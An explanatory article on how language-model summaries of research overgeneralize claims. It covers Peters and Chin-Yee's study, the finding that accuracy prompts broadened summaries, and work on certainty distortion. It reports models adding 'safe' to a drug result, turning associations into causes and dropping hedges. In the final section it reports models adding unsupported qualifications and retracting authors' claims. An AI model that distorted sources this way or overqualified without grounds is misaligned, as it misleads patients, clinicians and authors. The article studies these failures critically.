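# Preserving the scope of claims in summaries written by language models

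## What does it mean for a summary to preserve the scope of a claim?

People increasingly learn about research from summaries written by language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The scope of a study's claim is the range of people, conditions, time periods and comparisons it covers. A limit is any part of a sentence that narrows that scope, such as a population, a dose or the word "some". A summary preserves scope if its claim covers the same range as the claim in the source, the text the model was given to summarize. If the summary's claim covers more, it is an overgeneralization.

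In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, investigators concluded that weekly injections of 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. Body-mass index did not change. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease. The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 model summaries with their sources.

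| | Investigators' conclusion | Model's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Population | youths with type 2 diabetes | the same |
| Other treatment | with or without metformin or basal insulin | missing |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg, once a week | missing |
| Comparator | placebo | missing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | missing |
| Effect on BMI | none | missing |
| Tense | past | present |
| Safety | no statement | "safe" |
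| Use in practice | no statement | "treatment option" |

The model kept the population and the outcome but dropped four limits and a negative result. It also changed "superior to placebo" to "effective", which removes the comparison, and added the word "safe". The trial did record side effects. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of this class of drugs in young people, reports that 69% of the placebo group had adverse events, compared with 75% and 73% of the two dulaglutide groups. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more frequent on the drug, though mostly mild. Calling the drug safe is a judgment about these results that the investigators' conclusion does not make.

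The model's claim may still be true. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved dulaglutide for patients aged 10 and over, and a doctor who knows the wider evidence might agree with the whole claim. But someone who asks for a summary of this abstract wants to know what this trial found, and the trial could have had the same results even if the drug stopped working in the second year. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore compare summaries with the source and leave open whether the wider claim is true.

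Human writers widen claims too. HCPLive, a medical trade outlet, put both "effective" and "safe" in its headline about the same trial, but its article gave the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. A reader who sees only the model's sentence doesn't get those details.

### How a claim widens

The simplest way to widen a claim's scope is to leave out part of the description of the population, or a quantifier (a word or number for how many, such as "some", "most" or "75%"). One of the abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used compares aspirin with enoxaparin, another drug against blood clots, in patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. It counts clots within 90 days. In LLaMA's summary, enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after hip or knee replacement, with no mention of osteoarthritis or the 90 days.

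Such a cut often leaves a generic, a general statement with no quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The change from a quantified claim to a generic was the most common kind of widening in the study. Generics don't specify how many cases they cover. *MGEN*, a collection of such sentences by Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025), gives two examples: "ravens are black" is true of most ravens, while "ticks carry Lyme disease" is true of few ticks. Scientific generics vary in the same way. Lemeire notes in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* that "sound waves carry gravitational mass" is about every sound wave, whereas "Americans overestimate social class mobility" reports an average across a sample. A specialist can usually supply the missing quantity from background knowledge, but the reader of a summary often can't.

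Changing a claim from past to present tense can also broaden it from the sample to a whole population. The developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan, in an article from UC Santa Cruz (2019), contrasts what the 5-year-olds in a study "did" with what 5-year-olds "do". In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, but ChatGPT wrote in its summary that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

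A fourth change turns an association into a cause. One abstract reports that, among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a somewhat lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee classify this example as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is more misleading. A woman who reads "lowers" will expect her own risk to fall if she changes her habits, which an association alone does not establish. Their coding scheme has no category for causation, so they would miss a summary that made only this change.

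In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) matched findings from papers with reports of them in news articles and tweets, and had people with a degree in the field or a related one label both versions. The causal relation changed in 54% of the 800 pairs, but only 14% of the news pairs and 12% of the tweet pairs went from a correlation or an explicit denial of any relation to causation.

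A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation. One paper states that its findings "have immediate implications for government communicators". Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider using" more formal designs. Going from a result to advice requires premises about costs, alternatives and values, which the researchers may have had good reason to leave out.

Finally, a model can drop a hedge, which is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that lowers the expressed certainty of a claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to COPD without qualification. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that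 the radiologist had listed only as a possibility.

### Scope, certainty and spin

Dropping the hedge, unlike the other changes, states the claim with more confidence than the source does but leaves the people and period it covers the same. This is called certainty inflation, and it can occur without any change of scope.

A summary can also broaden a claim while keeping or adding hedges. Wührl and colleagues describe a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and adolescents' dieting. The news report said that parents who talk to their kids about weight "could" be causing eating disorders. It changed fathers to parents, adolescents to kids and a correlation to a cause, yet it is more tentative than the paper. LLaMA's sentence about enoxaparin also opens with a hedge, "the study suggests", so a check that looked only for missing hedges would pass both.

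Wording also affects how broad and how credible readers find a claim. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. They added 100 sets of chatbot ratings. Compared with the generic, the past tense lowered a claim's perceived breadth by 0.36 on a five-point scale, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. The past tense raised credibility very slightly (by 0.05), while hedging lowered it by 0.14. The rise is too small to matter in practice, but it suggests that a writer can narrow a claim without making it less believable.

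Spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than its data support. It differs from overgeneralization, which is judged against the source text rather than the data. If an abstract contains spin, a model can preserve the scope of every claim in it and still repeat the spin.

Widening a claim also differs somewhat from inventing facts. If a summary said the dulaglutide trial lasted 52 weeks, that would be an invention, and anyone who checked the abstract would catch it. A summary can widen a claim just by leaving out a few of the source's words. Peters and Chin-Yee nonetheless call overgeneralization a subtle form of "hallucination", the usual name for a model's inventions. That term fits the addition of "safe" better than the omission of the 26 weeks.

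How well people recognize these changes depends on what they look for. The coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study searched for grammatical signs such as a present-tense verb or a missing quantifier, and their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wührl and colleagues asked people which of two findings was more general, and agreement on a similar scale was only about 0.20. Belem and colleagues got about 0.25 when they asked which of two texts expressed more certainty. Grammar is easy to code, but it is a proxy for what readers will take a sentence to mean, and readers differ a good deal on that.

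### Which limits a summary has to keep

No summary can keep every limit. *Pediatric diabetes update* lists more of them for the dulaglutide trial: 46 centres in nine countries, enrolment between December 2016 and December 2020, a BMI above the 85th percentile, a starting blood sugar measure within a set range, and stable doses of any metformin or insulin. The investigators left all of these out of their conclusion, and omitting the number of countries did not make it an overgeneralization.

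A workable test is that a limit on a claim matters if dropping it would change what a reader believes or does. Bowker gives this idea a philosophical basis in *A Problem for Generic Generalisations in Scientific Communication*. In his main example, from an April 2020 press conference, Daniel Koch of the Swiss public health office said grandparents could hug their grandchildren again because "children are not infectious." Some news outlets took this to mean that children never pass on the coronavirus, others that they rarely do. Bowker argues that the difference was harmless for the question about hugging, since either reading supports a yes, though he grants that one could dispute this. The difference mattered more when people quoted the remark in the debate about reopening schools, because with many children in one building, "rarely" and "never" can lead to opposite decisions.

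So the same limit can be irrelevant to one question and essential to another. A doctor choosing between dulaglutide and a rival drug needs to know that the comparison was with a placebo, because the trial doesn't show which of the two drugs works better. A family whose child may take the drug for years needs to know that the result is for 26 weeks. A parent hoping for weight loss needs to know the result for BMI. The phrase about metformin and insulin is a harder case because it widens the claim as much as it narrows it. The result covers patients with those treatments as well as patients without them.

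The test's weakness is that it depends on who the reader is, which a summarizer often does not know. Bowker concedes that future questions can be hard to foresee. For a treatment trial, though, a summarizer can reasonably assume that somebody will prescribe or take the drug, which is a reason to keep the population, dose, comparator and duration by default. A version that keeps them is only nine words longer than the model's claim: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than placebo in 10- to 17-year-olds with type 2 diabetes, without changing BMI."

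The past tense alone is probably not enough to convey a claim's scope. Laypeople in the study by Peters and colleagues rated past-tense conclusions as much more widely applicable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Readers who don't take "was" as a limit on the claim may still notice an explicit detail such as "26-week".

Generics still have a legitimate place. They are easy to understand, and Bowker adds that they convey a lawlike connection, whereas "most people with disease X develop disease Y" could be true by coincidence. He worries that heavily qualified wording may lead readers to underrate a solid result. Whether a study warrants a generic depends on its evidence. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, in *Hasty Generalizations and Generics in Medical Research*, cite the sample's size and diversity, and knowledge of the conditions under which a result carries over to other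 settings. A writer can also choose a narrower generic. Koch could have said that children with COVID-19 pose a low risk to their grandparents, which is just as simple but of little use in an argument about schools.

A summarizer has less freedom to generalize than a scientist does. It may repeat a generic claim already in the source, or introduce one if every plausible reading of it would give the reader the same answer. A summarizer that broadens a finding because the wider literature supports the broader claim may give good advice, but it is no longer summarizing that source.

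### How a summarizer is made and used

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. The model picks up facts this way, and also habits of phrasing, such as the frequent use of generics. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues searched part of one such collection for general statements with a plural subject and found 3.2 million generics, compared with just under a million sentences containing any of eleven quantifying words such as "most" or "usually". Scientists often use generics too. According to UC Santa Cruz, DeJesus, Callanan and their co-authors found generic language in 89% of the research summaries from nearly 1,150 psychology articles.

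Models also seem to treat generics as broad claims. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on reasoning from sentences like "birds fly". Most either confused conclusions that allow exceptions with strict deductions or read the generic as a claim about all birds. In the ratings that Peters and colleagues collected, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek judged scientific conclusions more widely applicable than laypeople did. A model that treats "some patients improved" and "patients improve" as closer in meaning than they are might be more likely to replace the first with the second, though neither result establishes that such readings cause overly broad summaries.

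Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For a dedicated summarizer, each example pairs a document with a summary written by a person, such as a research paper with its abstract. For a general chatbot, the examples are requests and answers of many kinds, including summaries. Either way, the model learns to write like the examples, and so to leave out what their writers tended to leave out.

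In the next stage, preference training, people look at two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score new answers. They then adjust the summarizer so that its answers score higher. This procedure does not guarantee that anyone compares an answer with its source. A rater who reads two fluent summaries of the dulaglutide trial without opening the abstract cannot tell that the 26 weeks are missing.

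Once a model is trained, the prompt steers it. The prompt contains the instruction ("summarize this abstract") and the source text. The company that runs a chatbot usually adds its own instructions, which the user does not see, and can rewrite the user's request before the model receives it.

The last step is decoding, which turns the model's word probabilities into text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the decoding procedure picks one, and the process repeats. Suppose a summary has reached "Dulaglutide". If the next word is "was", a phrase like "superior to placebo" can follow naturally, whereas "is" makes a phrase like "an effective treatment" more likely. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0 the procedure always picks the most probable word, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Programmers who use a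 model through its developer interface can often set the temperature. In an ordinary chat window the company sets it, often without disclosing the value, and the user can change only the prompt.

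## Why did asking for accuracy make summaries broader?

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked six models to summarize medical abstracts accurately, five of them gave generalized conclusions more often than they did after a plain request for a summary. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 in 100 summaries to 87. Nobody has established why. The way the researchers counted explains part of the increase, since some of the extra "generalized" summaries only kept a broad claim that the abstract had already made. But that accounts for very little of DeepSeek's rise.

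### How the study worked

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 research abstracts, taking the 25 most recent as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and four covered science more widely, including *Nature* and *Science*. They also collected 100 full articles on clinical studies, each with a summary from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for clinicians.

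The ten models date from 2023 to early 2025. The older ones are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They used some models through the developer interface and others through the ordinary chat window, and collected 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

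The study compared three prompts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The step-by-step prompt included the words "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The accuracy prompt included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Six of the ten models received all three.

Two coders then read every text and checked its claims about results for generics, findings in the present tense, and recommendations. They classed a text as "generalized" if it had at least one of these and "restricted" if it had none. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them separately, and agreement was high.

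The main measure is the excess of generalized summaries over generalized source texts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalized. Under the simple prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them were generalized, so its excess is 45. The researchers also compared each summary with its own source and counted the generalized summaries whose source was restricted.

To compare sources and prompts they used a mixed logistic regression, which for the abstracts has roughly this form:

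log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + source + temperature + retest + prompt + u

Here p is the probability that a text is generalized, and u is an adjustment for each abstract, included because many summaries share the same abstract. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, so the accuracy prompt's coefficient of 0.640 gives an odds ratio of e^0.640, or 1.90. An odds ratio of about 2 means that the odds roughly double, not the frequency. With the accuracy prompt, ChatGPT-4o's generalized summaries rose from 65 to 80, which more than doubles the odds (from 1.86 to 4) but raises the frequency by less than a quarter.

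### How much the models generalized

Across all models and prompts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. The odds ratio was about 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3. Repeating the tests made no significant difference. A temperature of 0 was associated with much lower odds of a generalized conclusion than a temperature of 0.7.

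Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the abstracts. This is weak support for Claude 3.7, which produced 40 generalized summaries of the medical abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet the researchers list it among the six models that did differ significantly. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the threshold of 0.025 that they had set. Claude's count also rose with each version tested, from 19 to 31 to 40.

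When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized full articles, the pooled odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in summaries from *Journal Watch* (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The separate ratios for the three models range from about 2 to 29. The *Journal Watch* summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee note that experts write *Journal Watch* for other experts, and that a university press office might generalize more.

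Some of the coverage broadened these results. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, but the comparison with experts included no Llama model. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* and Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings* both mention "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the excess for one model under one prompt, and the study measured the breadth of conclusions, not their accuracy.

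### The effect of the accuracy prompt

The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26, p = 0.02). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.59). On the medical abstracts, the excess of generalized conclusions over the originals was as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
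|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

The models responded very differently. Across all six, the accuracy prompt added a net 71 generalized summaries, 41 of them from DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, the share of generalized summaries rises only from 54% to 60%. With 100 abstracts per prompt, ChatGPT-4o's 15-point increase is probably more than chance, but the changes for GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3.3 and Claude 3.5 could easily be noise. The step-by-step prompt's null result combines large changes in opposite directions, including a 22-point increase for DeepSeek and a 13-point decrease for LLaMA 3.3.

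The p-value of 0.02 is just below the threshold of 0.025, which the researchers had halved from the usual 0.05 because they ran two regressions on the abstracts. If they had halved it again to account for testing two special prompts, the result would not have been significant. But the regression that separated the ten models gave strong evidence that the prompt matters in some way (p < 0.001).

The 1.90 may not be an average over the models. Peters and Chin-Yee don't say which of the two regressions it comes from, and its standard error (0.275) is larger than the one for comparing all summaries with the originals (0.193). An average would normally be more precise than that comparison, because at least 800 summaries used the accuracy prompt and there were only 200 originals. The regression that separated the models also let the prompt's effect vary between them, so its basic prompt coefficient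 can describe a single reference model. The table is therefore a safer guide than the odds ratio. It shows a large effect in DeepSeek, a moderate one in ChatGPT-4o and little that is certain in the other models.

### What counts as a generalized conclusion

For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee also break the changes down by type. Under every prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that changed from past to present tense, and the number that narrowed a generalized abstract equals the number that changed from present to past. For these models, then, a summary in effect counted as generalized if it was in the present tense.

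The accuracy prompt led GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to shift into the present tense more often, but not to introduce more generics. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized all 200 abstracts, the prompt raised its tense shifts from 23 to 33, while the number of summaries that introduced a generic stayed at 31. For GPT-4 Turbo, tense shifts rose from 41 to 47 and new generics fell from 51 to 47. New recommendations remained rare but increased from 3 to 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 5 to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo. There is no such breakdown for the newer models.

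Some of the increase came from summaries becoming more faithful. Under the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowed nine abstracts that had made a generalized claim, but under the accuracy prompt it narrowed only two. The other seven summaries kept the breadth of their source, and the regression counts them among the 17 generalized conclusions that the accuracy prompt added for this model. The same change accounts for four of the ten added for GPT-4 Turbo. By contrast, 38 of the 41 added for DeepSeek broadened an abstract that had made a restricted claim.

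The choice of journals also affects the result. A generalized conclusion already appeared in 54% of the original abstracts, but in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts compared with 88 of the 100 others. For the non-medical abstracts, the four older models each produced between 83 and 91 generalized summaries under the simple prompt, close to the original 88. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense. By this measure, a model that puts every finding in the present tense will look biased when it summarizes *The Lancet*, even though it will look faithful when it summarizes *Nature*.

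Two of the published examples each count as one overgeneralization, but only the second would be likely to mislead a patient. In the first, the abstract reports that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers than no surgery. DeepSeek wrote that the study concluded it "is associated" with fewer, and kept both the population and the comparison. In the second, the abstract reports that a procedure for severely blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" and added that it offered significant benefits.

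The coding can also miss a broadened claim. "Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes" leaves out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, but would still count as restricted because it is in the past tense.

The 2025 coding counts hedged generics, such as "the study suggests that enoxaparin is more effective", as full generalizations, but it treats past-tense claims as restricted. In their later survey, Peters and colleagues put hedged generics in a category of their own, and readers took hedges and the past tense to narrow a claim about equally.

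Yes-or-no coding also makes longer summaries more likely to be counted as containing a generalized claim. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing one, a four-sentence summary has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and an eight-sentence summary has a 57% chance. The regression did not adjust for length, so if the accuracy prompt led models to write more, some of its effect could come from length alone.

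### Whether the abstract is the right standard

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the models drifted from the wording of the abstracts but doubts that this is a fault. He argues that abstracts are among the most compressed and cautious parts of a paper. Scientists routinely generalize further than the models did in their discussion sections, where they explain what the results might mean, and readers expect a summary to do some of that explaining. He therefore thinks the study measures fidelity to a text, which can't show whether a broader claim is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

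Peters and Chin-Yee accept that the evidence sometimes warrants a broad claim. They base their standard on the user's request, which is for a summary of one particular text. Its authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

Grawitch's point applies well to the sentence about bariatric surgery, but less well to the word "safe" that LLaMA added to the dulaglutide result. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries with full articles, and the odds ratio for that comparison was even higher, at 6.72.

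An overly strict standard cannot explain why the prompt asking for accuracy produced broader summaries. The summaries from all three prompts covered the same abstracts and were coded by the same rules, so the strictness should inflate all three counts. Also, a user who writes "do not introduce any inaccuracies" has asked for the fidelity that Grawitch thinks readers of summaries do not usually want.

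### Does it still happen?

Developers have since replaced all ten models, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the three-prompt comparison on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one article is too little evidence for a conclusion. Belem and colleagues tested other instructions on more recent models and found that these instructions reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

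Overclaiming in general persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected evidence for it from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that qualified or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence on a scale from 1 to 5. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or more. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

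The ranking of developers differs from the one in 2025. About a quarter of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with about half of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Combining many documents is harder than summarizing one abstract, so the two rankings don't contradict each other. But the advice to choose Claude is based on old versions and one kind of task.

### Possible explanations

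Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to ironic rebound, the finding in psychology that people who try to suppress a thought may have it more often. A prompt that mentions inaccuracies might similarly make inaccuracies more likely. They did not test this, and they warn against treating models as if they were people.

The rebound analogy does not fit all of the study's data. The accuracy prompt mentions inaccuracies in general, so a rebound should also produce wrong doses and wrong numbers, which the researchers did not count. The analogy also can't explain the effect of the step-by-step prompt, which forbids nothing but raised the excess by 22 points in DeepSeek and by 10 in ChatGPT-4o, more than half the increase from the accuracy prompt in each model.

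Perhaps the word "inaccuracies" instead steers a model towards an authoritative style. Textbooks and clinical guidelines state facts in the present tense and often give advice, and the two GPT models moved in this direction. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, people and models chose the best way to report a statistically significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", 52% of the time, and often justified it as "confident". Only 6% of people picked it, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". However, DeepSeek also preferred "this study suggests" (56%), even though it reacted most strongly to the accuracy prompt. The survey used a later version of DeepSeek, and a model's answer about good wording may not match how it writes, so the survey is weak evidence for or against this explanation.

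In the same survey, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek treated the past tense as less of a limit on a claim than laypeople did. An instruction to avoid inaccuracies may therefore do little to make a model keep "was". This could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made summaries broader.

Both special prompts may simply have produced longer answers, or answers that end with a sentence on the study's overall meaning. Several of the published overgeneralizations occur in sentences that begin with phrases like "The key takeaway is" or "Overall, the study suggests". This would explain why DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o generalized more under both prompts, but not why LLaMA 3.3 generalized less when told to work step by step. This explanation is the easiest to check, because the summaries are public and anyone can count their words.

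Peters and Chin-Yee suggest preference training as a reason why models overgeneralize, but it does not by itself explain why adding one sentence asking for accuracy would make them overgeneralize more.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding different instructions to the same request for a summary. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of change compared with the simple prompt:

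| Added instruction | If the cause is rebound | If it is authoritative style | If it is length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be accurate" | no change | broader | broader |
| "Do not introduce any inaccuracies", with a fixed word count | broader | broader | no change |
| "Do not generalize", with a fixed word count | much broader | no change | no change |
| "Write like a medical textbook", with a fixed word count | no change | broader | no change |

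The experiment would need several wordings of each instruction, so that the result did not depend on one sentence, and coders who did not know which prompt had produced each summary. The coders should record the population, dose, comparator and duration separately from the tense. They should also count plain factual errors, because the rebound explanation predicts more of them. The experiment would also need more summaries than Peters and Chin-Yee had, which was 100 or 200 per model. Detecting a six-point difference, the average rise when DeepSeek is excluded, with 80% probability takes about 1,000 summaries per prompt, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compares summaries of the same abstract.

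## Which instructions keep a summary closer to its source?

Instructions work best when they specify what the summary must keep and the model has the full source. In one experiment, that combination cut the share of overstated conclusions by more than half. No instruction tested so far eliminates overstatement, and general requests for accuracy have reduced it in some models and increased it in others.

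### How often models change the certainty of a claim

Belem and colleagues studied certainty rather than scope. They use "certainty distortion" for any change in how confidently a text states its claim. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change from a source to its rewritten version is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite is more certain than the source, which is called certainty inflation, and a negative δ means that it is more tentative. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ, so it counts changes in both directions and ignores their size.

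Nobody can measure c(x) directly from a text. Earlier researchers trained small models to score one text at a time, but these scores barely separate strong claims from stronger ones. One model scored a sentence in which findings "suggested" something at 0.997 and a version in which they "strongly support" it at 0.999. Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side, labeled Text A and Text B with no indication of which was the original. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Belem and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, and they counted the pair as a tie if the two answers favored different texts.

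To validate this judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini predicted the average opinion better than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. In a trial with an earlier version of the prompt, it caught 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases, but it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably the judge's error.

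The sources were 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist would. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The table gives the distortion rates in percent:

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
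|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes are slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, the rates for news fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. But most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one finding was that the culture of a medical specialty and the influence of peers "appears to be" important in decisions about antibiotics, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them.

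Shortening explains only part of this, since a model that cuts words may cut hedges. Several models still raised the certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Larger models were not reliably better. On news rewriting, the rate was 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7% for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) did no better than GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). However, a smaller share of the full GPT-5.4's changes were upward.

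The researchers also had the models paraphrase and summarize 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to what most users ask for. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts. That is a smaller share than for single sentences, but the changes were more often increases, with 3 to 11 for every decrease. These figures are provisional because nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human ratings on whole abstracts.

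### Three instructions, added one at a time

Belem and colleagues then added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings, one after another: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". The three together lowered the average distortion rate across the five models from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

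Most of that improvement came from the first two instructions, which didn't mention certainty. With those alone, the rates were already about 43% and 47%. But increases still outnumbered decreases until the third instruction brought them roughly into balance.

Errors that balance out on average can still mislead individual readers. Suppose ten patients each read a different summary. Two of the summaries turn "may help" into "helps", and two others turn "helps" into "may help". The average certainty is right, and four patients have the wrong idea about their treatment. Balanced errors would be harmless to someone who only wanted an average over thousands of summaries, but a reader usually sees one. The third instruction even seems to have made one kind of error slightly more common, raising the share of paraphrases that lost certainty from about 18% to about 21%.

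The prompts may have made the task harder than ordinary summarizing. The paraphrasing prompt included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so to preserve a "may", a model had to find another word of the same strength. The news prompt encouraged a style in which researchers "have discovered" things. A prompt that lets the model copy the source's hedges might work better. The effect of the certainty instruction alone is also unclear, because it was always the last of three instructions.

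"Do not hallucinate" resembles the warning against inaccuracies that Peters and Chin-Yee used, but it did not backfire. The share of paraphrases with inflated certainty fell from 26.7% with no added instruction to 24.6% with this one. This is some evidence against the idea that mentioning an error makes a model more likely to commit it. It isn't a clean test, because "Do not hallucinate" always followed a positive instruction to preserve meaning.

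The two studies don't directly conflict. One measured certainty in rewritten sentences, and the other looked for generics, the present tense and recommendations in summaries of abstracts. A summary that changes "the study suggests that the drug was effective" to "the study suggests that the drug is effective" keeps the hedge but would count as generalized in the second study. The studies also tested different models, with only LLaMA 3.3 70B in both, and the accuracy prompt hardly changed that model's results.

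### Asking for accuracy can also make a text too cautious

A request for accuracy can produce the opposite error in newer models, which may add unnecessary qualifications. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, with no other text from those papers. The researchers counted qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported, such as a remark that the gains "do not by themselves establish" the conclusion.

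When the models only polished a paragraph, they added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra added far more. In paragraphs that analyse results, it wrote 1.30 of them per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims outright across all the paragraphs.

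Models also qualified their claims when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. When asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 produced as many qualifications as they did with the peer-review prompt, and GPT-6 Astra produced about 80% as many. Asking GPT-6 Astra to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants had a smaller effect, but still a much larger one than asking it to polish the text.

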